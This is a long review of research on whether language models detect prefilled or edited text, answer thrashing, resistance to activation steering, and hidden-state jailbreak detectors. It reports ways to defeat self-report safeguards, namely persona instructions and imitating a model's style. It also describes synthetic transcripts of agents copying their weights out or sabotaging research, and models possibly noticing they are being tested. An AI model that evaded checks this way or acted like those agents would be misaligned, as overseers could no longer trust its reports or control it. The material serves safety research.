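| Gemma 3 27B | 48.5% | 14.2% | 35.4% | 34.2 | 13.1 |

The Qwen models' gap between prefilled and freely written answers vanished when the prefill was an irrelevant passage. Qwen3-14B had looked like the best detector of prefills, yet it claimed 84.1% of these answers, about the same as for answers it had written freely. In the two-by-two test, its reports changed with harmful content but not with harmless coercion, so it behaves like a content classifier.

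Activations in two Qwen3 models fit this reading. At the end of the follow-up question, activity along the refusal direction was higher after a harmful prefill than after a free answer, by 22% in Qwen3-8B and 9% in Qwen3-14B. The researchers found no clear difference in the Llama and Gemma models they measured.

Gemma's gap grew with the harmless prefill, so harmful content can't fully explain it. We'd expect this from a model that compares the text with what it was going to write, but it isn't strong evidence of conflict. A paragraph about photosynthesis is obviously the wrong reply to a request for a phishing email, so a model could call it an accident without consulting any earlier plan or recognising that someone else inserted it. Llama 3.1 8B falls in between, with a gap about half as large for harmless prefills as for harmful ones.

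A more direct test for conflict would need a harmless, relevant and fluent prefill that differs from the model's usual answer only in the option chosen, as in the earlier example of indie and blockbuster games.

### How the wording changes the answer

A useful self-report shouldn't depend much on the wording of the question. After a harmful prefill, a fully accurate model would say both that it hadn't meant the answer and that someone had tampered with it. Qwen3-14B often said it hadn't meant the answer, but it denied tampering in 99.9% of prefilled cases and 100% of free ones, so asking about tampering didn't help tell the two apart.

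Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did somewhat better. Llama denied tampering in 97.5% of free cases and 83.4% of prefilled ones, a gap of 14.1 points, and Gemma's gap was 17.4 points. Both still denied tampering after most prefills. The intention question offers "an accident" as an easy explanation, while the tampering question requires the model to suggest that a third party interfered. Lederman and Mahowald found that results also depended on the question in a similar way. Without an injection, they prefilled an out-of-place word such as "Bread" where the model would normally have acknowledged the instructions with "Ok". Neither model then reported an injected thought.

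The check also depends on the model's other instructions. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test after telling the models to be gullible, insecure and eager to please. On the intention question, Qwen3-14B's gap across all requests fell from 41.8 points to −2.9, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 27.6 to −0.6. Gemma 3 12B kept a gap of only 2.7 points. The instruction did not mention prefills or who had written what, so an attacker who can write a model's instructions could disable this check by describing the personality the model should have.

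### Training models to report prefills

Because the models' reports were poor, the researchers tried to improve them by training nine of the models to claim their free answers and disown prefilled ones. They used three training methods and tested the models on 584 harmful requests held out from training.

On the intention question, every method widened the gap between the share of free answers and the share of prefilled answers that a model claimed as intended, in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63.0 and 67.0. Most of the increase came from fewer false alarms, as the model claimed between 71.1% and 79.5% of its free answers, up from 39.9%. It also claimed fewer prefilled answers, between 4.1% and 16.4%, down from 19.2%.

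The improvement didn't carry over to the tampering question, where Llama's gap fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3. The models had apparently learned to answer one particular question rather than to recognise prefills in general.

Training also made most models more likely to comply with a harmful prefill, though the measured effect depends on which safety classifier judges the answers. With the larger of the two classifiers, attack success rose for every combination of model and method except one, where it fell by 0.9 points. The rise was largest in Gemma 3 27B, from 46.1% to about 69%, and at most 6.5 points in the other models. With the smaller classifier, Llama 3.1 8B became slightly safer.

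Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because a model uses the same weights to continue a prefill and to answer questions about it. The training conversations contained harmful prefilled answers, so adjusting the weights to improve the final reply could also change how the model continues such text. Retraining might also weaken refusals regardless of the final question. Training another copy on the same conversations with an unrelated final question would help distinguish these explanations.

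For now, Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on models to flag their own compromised answers, and recommend checking outputs with a separate safeguard.

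## How well frontier models recognise edited transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues tested open-weight models, mostly with harmful text. Wang and colleagues studied a similar question using harmless text, and also tested commercial models, including several versions of Claude and Gemini. They use the term *prefill awareness* for a model's ability to tell its own past output from text that someone has inserted or edited.

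In March 2026, four of the six researchers published early results on a forum. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues described models' ability to recognise edited transcripts as shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely expressed unless someone asked, although recent Claude models did well when prompted. In the June paper, the team called the ability "substantial". Both descriptions fit the data, because the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured and how they asked.

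### A test with harmless preferences

The test's 1,527 questions are harmless, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for recognition. They also exclude politics, ethics and anything with a correct answer. A model trained to stay neutral, for example, may reject a political opinion as out of character without noticing anything odd about the transcript. The questions instead ask about simple preferences, such as cotton or satin sheets, or a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn.

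Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice across all seven wordings on 652 questions, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 346. Eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

The researchers inserted text in three places. In the model's reasoning, they placed a few sentences that leaned towards one option and stopped mid-sentence. At the start of its answer, they placed 15 to 30 words that committed to an option. They also made up a complete earlier answer, after which the user said "Got it" and asked for a final choice. In the main experiment, the tested model had written all the inserted text itself when told to argue for a given option, so the style was fairly close to its own.

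The researchers then measured detection and resistance. *Detection* means the model says the text is foreign. After the model had answered, they asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. *Resistance* means the model's final choice departs from the inserted text, whether or not the model comments on it. GPT-5 judged the final choices.

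### What 67.6% accuracy means

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the opposing passages in its reasoning, a similar share of those at the start of its answer, and 9% of the made-up earlier answers. It flagged none of the answers that the researchers had left alone. To combine the two kinds of error, they used *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of inserted text that the model flags and the share of its own text that it accepts. For inserted reasoning, this gives

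$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(35.2\% + 100\%) = 67.6\%$$

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random. Opus scored 67.6% even though it missed nearly two thirds of the insertions, because it raised no false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings. It also wrongly flagged 2.6% of its own untouched answers in the test of openings and 4.0% in the test of earlier turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. These comparisons are rough because each model had its own set of questions.

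Opus did much better when it could reason before giving its verdict. It then detected 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 96%. For made-up earlier answers, balanced accuracy reached only about 70%, even with the better prompts. Asking Opus whether it had written every word, without mentioning an attack, produced worse results than the standard question in every condition.

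The 95% figure may not apply to hidden reasoning. Where a commercial service did not let the researchers write into a model's hidden reasoning, they put the reasoning in the visible answer, between tags. When Opus flagged such a passage and explained why, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, chiefly the visible tag. But the tag can't fully explain the result, because the published examples of untouched answers also contain it, and a balanced accuracy of 96% means that Opus accepted at least nine in ten untouched answers. The reason Opus gave may not be what caused its verdict, as with the invented explanations about bread in Lindsey's experiment.

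### Detection without resistance, and resistance without detection

Opus returned to its own choice after 48.6% of the opposing passages in its reasoning, more often than it flagged them. It often did only one of the two.

| Where the opposing text was inserted | Flagged as foreign | Flagged, but followed anyway | Not flagged, but resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
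| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, insertion locations and argument directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. How well a model detects inserted text therefore barely predicts how often it will resist.

That correlation compares overall rates, and individual answers can still show a link. For inserted reasoning, the published percentages imply that Opus resisted in about two thirds of the cases that it flagged and 39% of those it did not. This doesn't show that recognition caused the resistance, because in some cases resistance may have come first and made the insertion easier to detect. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had answered, and a model that argues for satin and then chooses cotton leaves a contradiction in the transcript. When Opus explained its verdicts, it cited such a contradiction in 50% of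 the earlier answers that it flagged and 16% of the reasoning passages.

To find out what affects each measure, Wang and colleagues varied whether the inserted text argued for or against the model's usual choice, and whether it was in the model's own words or another model's paraphrase. They report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. With an odds ratio of 4.73, a detection rate of 35% would become 72%. The table covers the four models that detected inserted text better than chance.

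| Model | Detection: opposing argument | Detection: another model's style | Resistance: opposing argument | Resistance: another model's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.74 | 4.73 | 32.4 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.77 | 5.73 | 16.8 | 1.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.72 | 22.7 | 6.54 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.72 | 0.99 | 13.5 | 0.61 |

In the Claude models, detection depends mainly on style and much less on whether the text opposes the model's preference. For Haiku, the effect of an opposing argument could be due to chance. By the standard set out at the beginning, these models are mostly detecting authorship rather than conflict. Gemini 3 Flash shows the reverse pattern, so its detections look more like a response to conflict, although it also disowned 7.9% of its own unedited answers in the reasoning test.

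Resistance depends on preference in all eight models, while style has small effects that differ in direction. For Opus, the apparent effect of style almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for differences between questions.

The odds ratios for resistance are large partly because of how the researchers defined it. A model that ignored every insertion and gave its usual answer would count as resisting every opposing argument and no agreeing ones. Better evidence comes from a separate test, for which the researchers brought back questions that Opus had answered less consistently. Resistance rose steeply with the number of times out of seven that Opus had made the same choice, while detection hardly changed. Resistance therefore increases with how settled the preference is, as we'd expect of a conflict signal.

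### Changing the style of the inserted text

Changing the style of the inserted passages can easily raise or lower the detection rate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in pirate dialect, Opus flagged 93%. DeepSeek V3 flagged none, even though they were full of words such as "matey". Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of passages rewritten in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks, but 96% of those rewritten in a cutesy internet style with stuttering and misspelt words. Near-zero detection with ordinary text therefore doesn't always mean that a model can't detect insertions.

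Imitation, by contrast, makes insertions harder to detect. The researchers showed each model five of its own untouched answers before it wrote the passages to be inserted. Opus's detection rate then fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier answers. Sonnet's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, but by less. An attacker with a few samples of a model's writing could thus defeat a safeguard that relies on asking the model whether its transcript was edited, at least when the model must answer without reasoning.

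### What resistance looks like

When a model resists, it reverses course in the text, which the first section listed as a possible conflict signal. In one case, the inserted opening recommended satin sheets for their "luxurious feel". Opus finished the sentence, wrote "Wait, you're asking about my preference, though", and finally favoured cotton.

Abrupt breaks such as "wait" or "hold on" are rare. They appeared in 4.9% of the 596 answers in which Opus resisted, whereas 62.6% contained a softer phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". In 40.3%, the model moved to its usual choice without acknowledging the change, so a monitor that searched for these phrases would miss many reversals.

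Silent reversals were most common after a made-up earlier answer, where they accounted for 53%. The user had just asked for a final choice, so the model may simply have answered the question from scratch. A reversal is better evidence of conflict when the model is continuing a sentence or an argument, because the preceding text makes it more likely to go on in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test on 331 weightier questions, some about everyday ethics and others about whether the model would endorse statements about seeking power. For inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. Opus usually rejected the inserted text but almost never said that someone else had written it. In one case, the made-up earlier answer condemned waking a niece for school, and Opus reversed the verdict but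 blamed its own "overthinking".

### Longer transcripts and misleading clues

Safety tests often use long transcripts of a model working as an agent, rather than the short exchanges that preference questions produce. The researchers took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of a company's systems or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off near the end, had a model continue it, and then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

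The 88% figure has no control. Measuring false alarms would require transcripts in which Opus itself had behaved this badly, and these are hard to obtain. A model that denied producing any serious misconduct, including its own, could get the same score.

They were able to include controls with harmless transcripts. Six models each produced coding sessions, agent tasks and everyday chats, and the researchers asked models whether they had written them. The coding sessions came from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The table gives balanced accuracy for four versions of the question. (For the Claude models, it leaves out transcripts by other Claude models.)

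| Model and transcript | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | Detailed explanation of prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chat | 49.8% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
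| GPT-5.2, chat | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

A general ability to recognise one's own writing should not vary this much. Opus 4.5 does well on code and near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 does the opposite. Reasoning before answering, which helped Opus 4.5 a lot with preference questions, removed nearly all of its advantage on code.

Part of the explanation is that some models judged authorship by whether the work had succeeded. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding sessions that had solved the problem than ones that had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones. A model that always answers "not me" correctly rejects every transcript from another model, but its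 balanced accuracy is 50%.

Inspect, the AI evaluation software used in the tests, also left clues. It stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When it reloaded a saved transcript and sent it to certain other models, it added the identifier in a tag at the end of the message. The tag did not appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the model received it as text. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the tag as its reason for disowning a message. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was 8.5 points lower with the tags, but this was a difference of only four cases, with 47 transcripts in each group.

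To remove differences between transcripts, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, each with one assistant message replaced by text from another source. The models rated how likely it was that the message had been inserted. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a random replaced message as more suspicious than a random original one 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini did so only 34% of the time, so it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious.

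The original messages came from public datasets, not from the model being tested, so this experiment measures whether a model can spot a message that doesn't match its surroundings. In one conversation about crime near an address in Virginia, the earlier replies were short and casual, and the replacement was a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% chance that someone had inserted it, citing the change of style. When asked only to continue the same conversation, Sonnet 4 copied the formal style and did not mention the inserted message. Across all 14 models, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering.

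### Consequences for safety tests

Researchers use prefills to attack models, as Struppek and colleagues did, and to put them in situations that rarely arise naturally. The transcripts of misbehaving agents come from a test of the second kind, which checks whether a model will continue misconduct it appears to have begun. Newer models do better on it. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

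The newer models may be better behaved, or better at recognising the earlier actions as wrong. They may also have noticed that the transcript was inserted, or that they were in a test. If they noticed either, the score would overstate their safety, because a model might stop misconduct that it attributes to someone else and still continue its own.

In the preference experiments, Opus often resisted text that it accepted as its own and often followed text that it had flagged, so a high detection rate doesn't show that recognition explains the good behaviour. A more direct check would be to rewrite the transcripts in the tested model's own style, confirm that detection falls, and see whether the model then continues the misconduct more often.

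Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure prefill awareness before releasing a model, and that evaluators report detection and resistance separately. They also advise inspecting the raw requests sent to a model, where the hidden tags would have been visible. Anthropic's decision to stop accepting prefills doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers could still show transcripts containing other models' messages to Opus 4.6.

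It is also hard to know when a test is realistic enough. The paper treats its main detection rates as lower bounds because better questions raised them, but Kirk, one of the researchers, wrote in a forum comment that it isn't clear whether any of these methods gives an upper or a lower bound. Kirk favours applying every reasonable measure and designing prefills that score low on all of them. A low detection rate isn't enough by itself, since G. and Lindsey found that inserted text can change a model's predictions through a process separate from the one behind its verdict.

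## Conflict without a hostile prompt: answer thrashing and resistance to steering

Models can also contradict themselves mid-answer when nobody has made a harmful request or put words in the model's turn, as somebody did in the experiments so far. Some Claude models have worked out one answer, repeatedly written another and complained about it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports pushing models' activations off topic and finding that one model sometimes broke off and started again. The topics were harmless, such as the area of a triangle, so recognising harmful content can't explain either behaviour.

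### Working out 24 and writing 48

In February 2026, Anthropic described *answer thrashing* in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on the model's abilities and safety released with it. A model that thrashes switches back and forth between two answers to a problem. Anthropic saw this while training Opus 4.6 and had also seen it in Opus 4.5.

The published example is a geometry problem about finding the area *S* of a triangle. Opus reaches the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives 24, but writes 48 and marks it as correct. It repeats the multiplication, gets 24, and then gives 48 as the final answer. It writes that it keeps writing 48 by accident, then writes 48 again. After more attempts, some in capital letters, it writes that a demon may have possessed it and that it will type 48 because its fingers are "possessed". In the answer itself, it derives 24 again but puts 48 in the box.

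The suspected cause is an error in the training data. In this kind of training, software rewards the model when its answer matches a stored one. The stored answer to this problem was 48, so the model earned more reward for the wrong number. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong stored answers, and suggests that the answer the model learned in training conflicted with its correct reasoning.

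Two interpretability tools supported this explanation. An attribution graph, the method Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the "bomb" jailbreak, linked the written 48 to a feature that promotes saying "48" and was already active in the problem statement. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. From one token of the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

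The "say 48" feature is the most informative evidence here because it was active before the model had written anything. Anthropic reports no matching measurement for 24, the other side of the conflict, and doesn't say whether switching off the "say 48" feature would stop the thrashing.

### Emotion-related features

Anthropic also found features related to emotion in these transcripts. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error was active in many of these cases, and one for frustration was active in some.

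None of these features is specific to thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The frustration feature also appeared when Opus was stuck on an integral and its working led back to *I* = *I*, although there were no competing answers.

In the April 2026 card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked the model's representations of named emotions through answer thrashing, averaging its activations over 40 episodes. According to *Section 5*, a web summary of that part of the card, the measurements came from linear probes built from activations on synthetic stories. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal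 when the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and returned to normal at the same points.

These readings rose as the wrong answer appeared, when the mistake was already in the text. They may therefore reflect a reaction to the mistake, or the start of the complaint about it. If they reflected a conflict that existed before the error, we'd expect them to rise before the wrong answer.

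Similar readings accompany ordinary failure. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a software tool returned no output in 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early and the "desperate" reading rose gradually, while the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Anthropic found that negative emotion often appeared in the text as well as in the internal readings, so it is hard to tell what the readings add to the text.

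### How often thrashing happens

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it stopped and returned an empty answer.

Mythos Preview also thrashed on variable names in code, so wrong stored answers aren't the only cause. *Answer Thrashing*, another page of the web summary, describes the model trying to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that many kinds of memorised sequences can cause the behaviour.

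Later system cards track broader behaviours during training, with no separate rate for thrashing among them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, covers general frustration, sustained uncertainty and frustrated outbursts. Mythos 5 was more prone to outbursts than the earlier Opus 4.8, which was more prone to anxious uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, defines sustained uncertainty as at least ten reversals of an answer. This occurred in at most 4% of Opus 5's sampled transcripts, but in more than 10% early in Opus 4.8's training. High expressed distress peaked at 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.4% for Mythos 5.

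These rates aren't comparable with the 0.01% for thrashing. In one transcript, Opus 5 changes its mind 30 times about a probability problem because it can't decide between two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. In the thrashing example, Opus 4.6 had already worked out that the answer was 24 and still wrote 48. A detector that counted reversals or exclamations would confuse indecision with thrashing.

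### Steering a model off topic

Thrashing arises by accident, but McKenzie and colleagues created a disagreement deliberately. They gave five open chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. While a model answered, they used *activation steering*, adding a direction for an unrelated concept to its activations at one layer for every token. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each answer into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, then scored each attempt.

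In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to Snell's law about how light bends.

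Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of the restarts improved the answer, and McKenzie and colleagues report these as a 3.8% rate of *endogenous steering resistance*. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. The five models differ in more than size, so the study can't show that size is the reason.

Without steering, the judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers. On these simple questions, detecting steering by restarts would therefore have given no false alarms but missed more than 90% of cases. Reasoning models would probably cause false alarms, because they often correct themselves in ordinary use.

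The result didn't depend on how the researchers built the steering directions. Directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, though from only 278 answers. Steering strength mattered more. Successful restarts were most common just below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

### Switching off 26 features

To find features involved in restarting, the researchers compared Llama's activations when its normal answers followed the right question with its activations when the same answers followed a wrong one. They found 26 features and set them to zero during steering. As a control, they zeroed random features of similar activity. They also repeated the main test on 20 new questions, because they had used the original 38 to find the features.

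| Condition, all with steering | Answers | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, no features switched off | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original questions, 26 features switched off | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original questions, random features switched off | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New questions, no features switched off | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New questions, 26 features switched off | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

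Switching off the 26 features removed about a quarter of the restarts on the original questions, while switching off random features removed none. These features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts happen without them.

The evidence from the new questions is weaker than it may look. McKenzie and colleagues report a 30 to 45% reduction in successful restarts, but switching off all 26 features reduced them by only about a quarter, from 12 answers to 9, which could easily be chance. The larger reductions came from switching off part of the set.

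It is also unclear what the features represent. Eighteen were more active when the answer didn't match the question, and eight when it did, though many of the differences were negligible. Switching off either group reduced restarts, which wouldn't be expected if only the features that respond to off-topic text mattered. The features' automatically generated labels range from hesitation to document formatting. The researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

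In 146 answers with a successful restart, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in 50 answers that were right the first time. In the episode that the researchers plotted, the features' activity began to change before the restart appeared in the text. But the features may simply respond to off-topic text, so a better comparison would be with answers that went off topic and never recovered.

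### Noticing the error and recovering from it

A restart could mean that the model had detected interference with its activations, as models sometimes do when researchers inject a concept and ask about it. Or the model might just have read its own off-topic text and corrected it. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled Llama-3.3-70B's response with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the model continue without steering.

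The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. The steered model, with no prefill, restarted on the same questions only 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The 2 to 3% rate is below the earlier 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without any internal sign of steering, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

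The model stays on topic after it restarts, even though the steering continues. The on-topic words it has just written might be enough to keep it going. To test this, the researchers scored the relevance of steered text in 447 episodes under three conditions. The average score was 8.7 with no help, 30.4 after an on-topic opening as long as the model's recovered passage, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. An on-topic opening therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

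McKenzie and colleagues do not settle what causes the rest. The model's corrective wording may be more effective than an ordinary on-topic opening, or restarting may activate other internal mechanisms. The comparison may also be unfair, because the researchers count an episode as steering resistance only if the final attempt is better than the first. If all 447 episodes met that definition, the model's own text came only from successful recoveries, while the comparison text was not selected this way.

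Restarts are also easy to encourage. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers instead of 7.4%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction likewise made it restart more often but no more successfully. A model can thus learn to write "wait, that's not right" without getting better at correcting itself, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of its internal state.

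### Conflict in harmless text

In the two-by-two test, an answer about probability that drifts into discussing body positions is coerced but harmless. But the prefill experiment suggests that restarts happen mostly because the text doesn't match the question, and that mismatch is visible without looking inside the model.

Thrashing fits the table less well because the boxed 48 isn't strictly a coerced output. The model writes it when asked plainly, and the pressure comes from its own training. Yet the conflict is unusually clear, since the transcript contains both the model's calculation and the answer that contradicts it. A detector that responded to thrashing would be detecting conflict, but an operator couldn't treat its alarm as evidence of an attack.

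Thrashing is also too rare for such a detector to be practical in ordinary use. At one case in 10,000 transcripts, a detector that caught every case with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. The rate in ordinary use is probably even lower, since Anthropic saw no such distress in pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. The signals may be more useful to developers, as Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks.

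The way researchers find their examples also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic published a few striking transcripts, shortened for the card, and McKenzie's group counted only explicit restarts. Both sets would miss cases where a model wrote the wrong answer or returned to the topic without comment. When every example contains a written complaint or correction, researchers can't easily tell whether an internal feature reflects the conflict or the words.

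There is some evidence that internal readings don't always depend on such words. The panic feature in Opus 4.6 was often active when the text expressed no distress. Anthropic also reports that when a user led Mythos 5 through a "ritual" for giving up its safety dispositions, the model's internal states appeared adversarial, although it didn't express this. But a reading that appears in so many situations is harder to use as a sign of any particular conflict.

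### Two readings of the distress

Thrashing might matter for the model's welfare. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has any, but treats thrashing as a concern in case it does. When its staff interviewed Opus 4.6 before release, the model described thrashing as a plausible source of bad experience, because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has worked out. If the model can suffer, a lasting conflict between what it computes and what it does is a reasonable place to look for suffering, and the negative emotion readings are consistent with that.

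The same evidence also has a purely mechanical explanation. A memorised sequence and a fresh calculation favour different next tokens, and the model sometimes outputs the memorised one. It then continues as a person might after repeated slips, with apologies, jokes and capital letters, and the emotion features track the tone of that text. The model's interview answer is also generated text, and Anthropic had given some of the interviewed instances a draft of the system card, its published constitution for Claude, or both.

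## Research detectors that read hidden states

Several research groups have built detectors meant to catch jailbreaks by reading the model's hidden states, usually before it has written anything. The detector runs the prompt through the model, records activations at one or more layers, reduces them to a score, and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. The designs differ mainly in how they compute the score. Their measured performance also depends on which harmless prompts the researchers chose for comparison and on whether the test attacks resemble the ones used to build the detector.

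### Comparing activations with words of refusal

HiddenDetect, a 2025 method for models that read images as well as text, looks for a tendency to refuse. At each layer it takes the activation *h* at the end of the prompt and multiplies it by the matrix *W*, which the model normally uses to turn its last activation into a score for every possible token. It then compares these scores with a vector *r* that marks tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry":

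$$s_{\text{layer}} = \cos(W h_{\text{layer}},\ r)$$

A high value means the model is leaning towards refusal words at that layer. The detector combines values from the layers that best separate a few harmful examples from harmless ones, so it needs very little data.

In the earlier experiments on refusal, persona framing and disguising the request as code both kept the refusal reading on the prompt low, so this approach may miss such attacks. Reading several layers helps if the tendency to refuse appears in the middle layers and fades before the output, but not if the attack prevents it from forming. A high score isn't a sign of coercion, since a plain harmful request that the model is about to refuse should also score high.

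### Patterns across layers

A detector can also learn from examples which patterns of activation accompany jailbreaks. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, did this with eight models, from Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The eight included base models, chat models and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety behaviour removed.

For each layer, they stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-way table *X*, indexed by prompt *n*, token position *t* and activation number *d*. They then approximated it with 20 patterns:

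$$X_{ntd} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{dr}$$

Here *b* gives the positions where pattern *r* appears, *c* gives the activations it involves, and *a* gives its strength in each prompt. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers per layer, which a small classifier uses to estimate the probability of a jailbreak.

Kadali and Papalexakis report high scores for all eight models on a measure called F1, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms:

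$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{attacks caught}}{2 \times \text{attacks caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{attacks missed}}$$

These scores are reported by layer, without separate detection and false positive rates. The jailbreaks became easy to separate in the early layers, even in base models not trained to refuse. Those models have no safety objective for a jailbreak to conflict with, so the classifier is probably detecting the distinctive style of jailbreak prompts rather than a conflict.

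They also used the classifier as a defence on the Llama model without safety behaviour. Whenever a layer's jailbreak probability exceeded 0.7, the software skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and disrupted 8.

These figures aren't detection and false positive rates, because a harmless prompt could lose several layers and still get a sensible answer. An incoherent reply to a jailbreak counted as a success. The paper also doesn't report results for the same jailbreaks without the defence, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

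The test attacks resembled the training attacks. Both came from the same public collection and consist mainly of persona prompts and instructions to ignore safety rules. Neither set includes attacks that a program has optimised against a model. Even so, most of the 22 jailbreaks the classifier missed were persona or role-play prompts, the most common type in its training data.

### Changes in uncertainty through the prompt

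*What Intermediate Layers Know* tests a score that needs no trained classifier. Like HiddenDetect, it applies the matrix *W* to the activations at an intermediate layer, but it does so for every token of the prompt. This gives a rough prediction of each next token, and the entropy of each prediction measures its uncertainty. The score depends on whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the prompt.

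Suppose the entropies at four successive tokens are 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.0 nats. Two of the three steps go down, so the *monotonicity* score for a downward trend is 2/3. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions instead. One of the six pairs rises and five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three standard collections of mostly plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a set of everyday requests, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. The study reports the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. It sets no threshold, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate.

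| Harmless comparison set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
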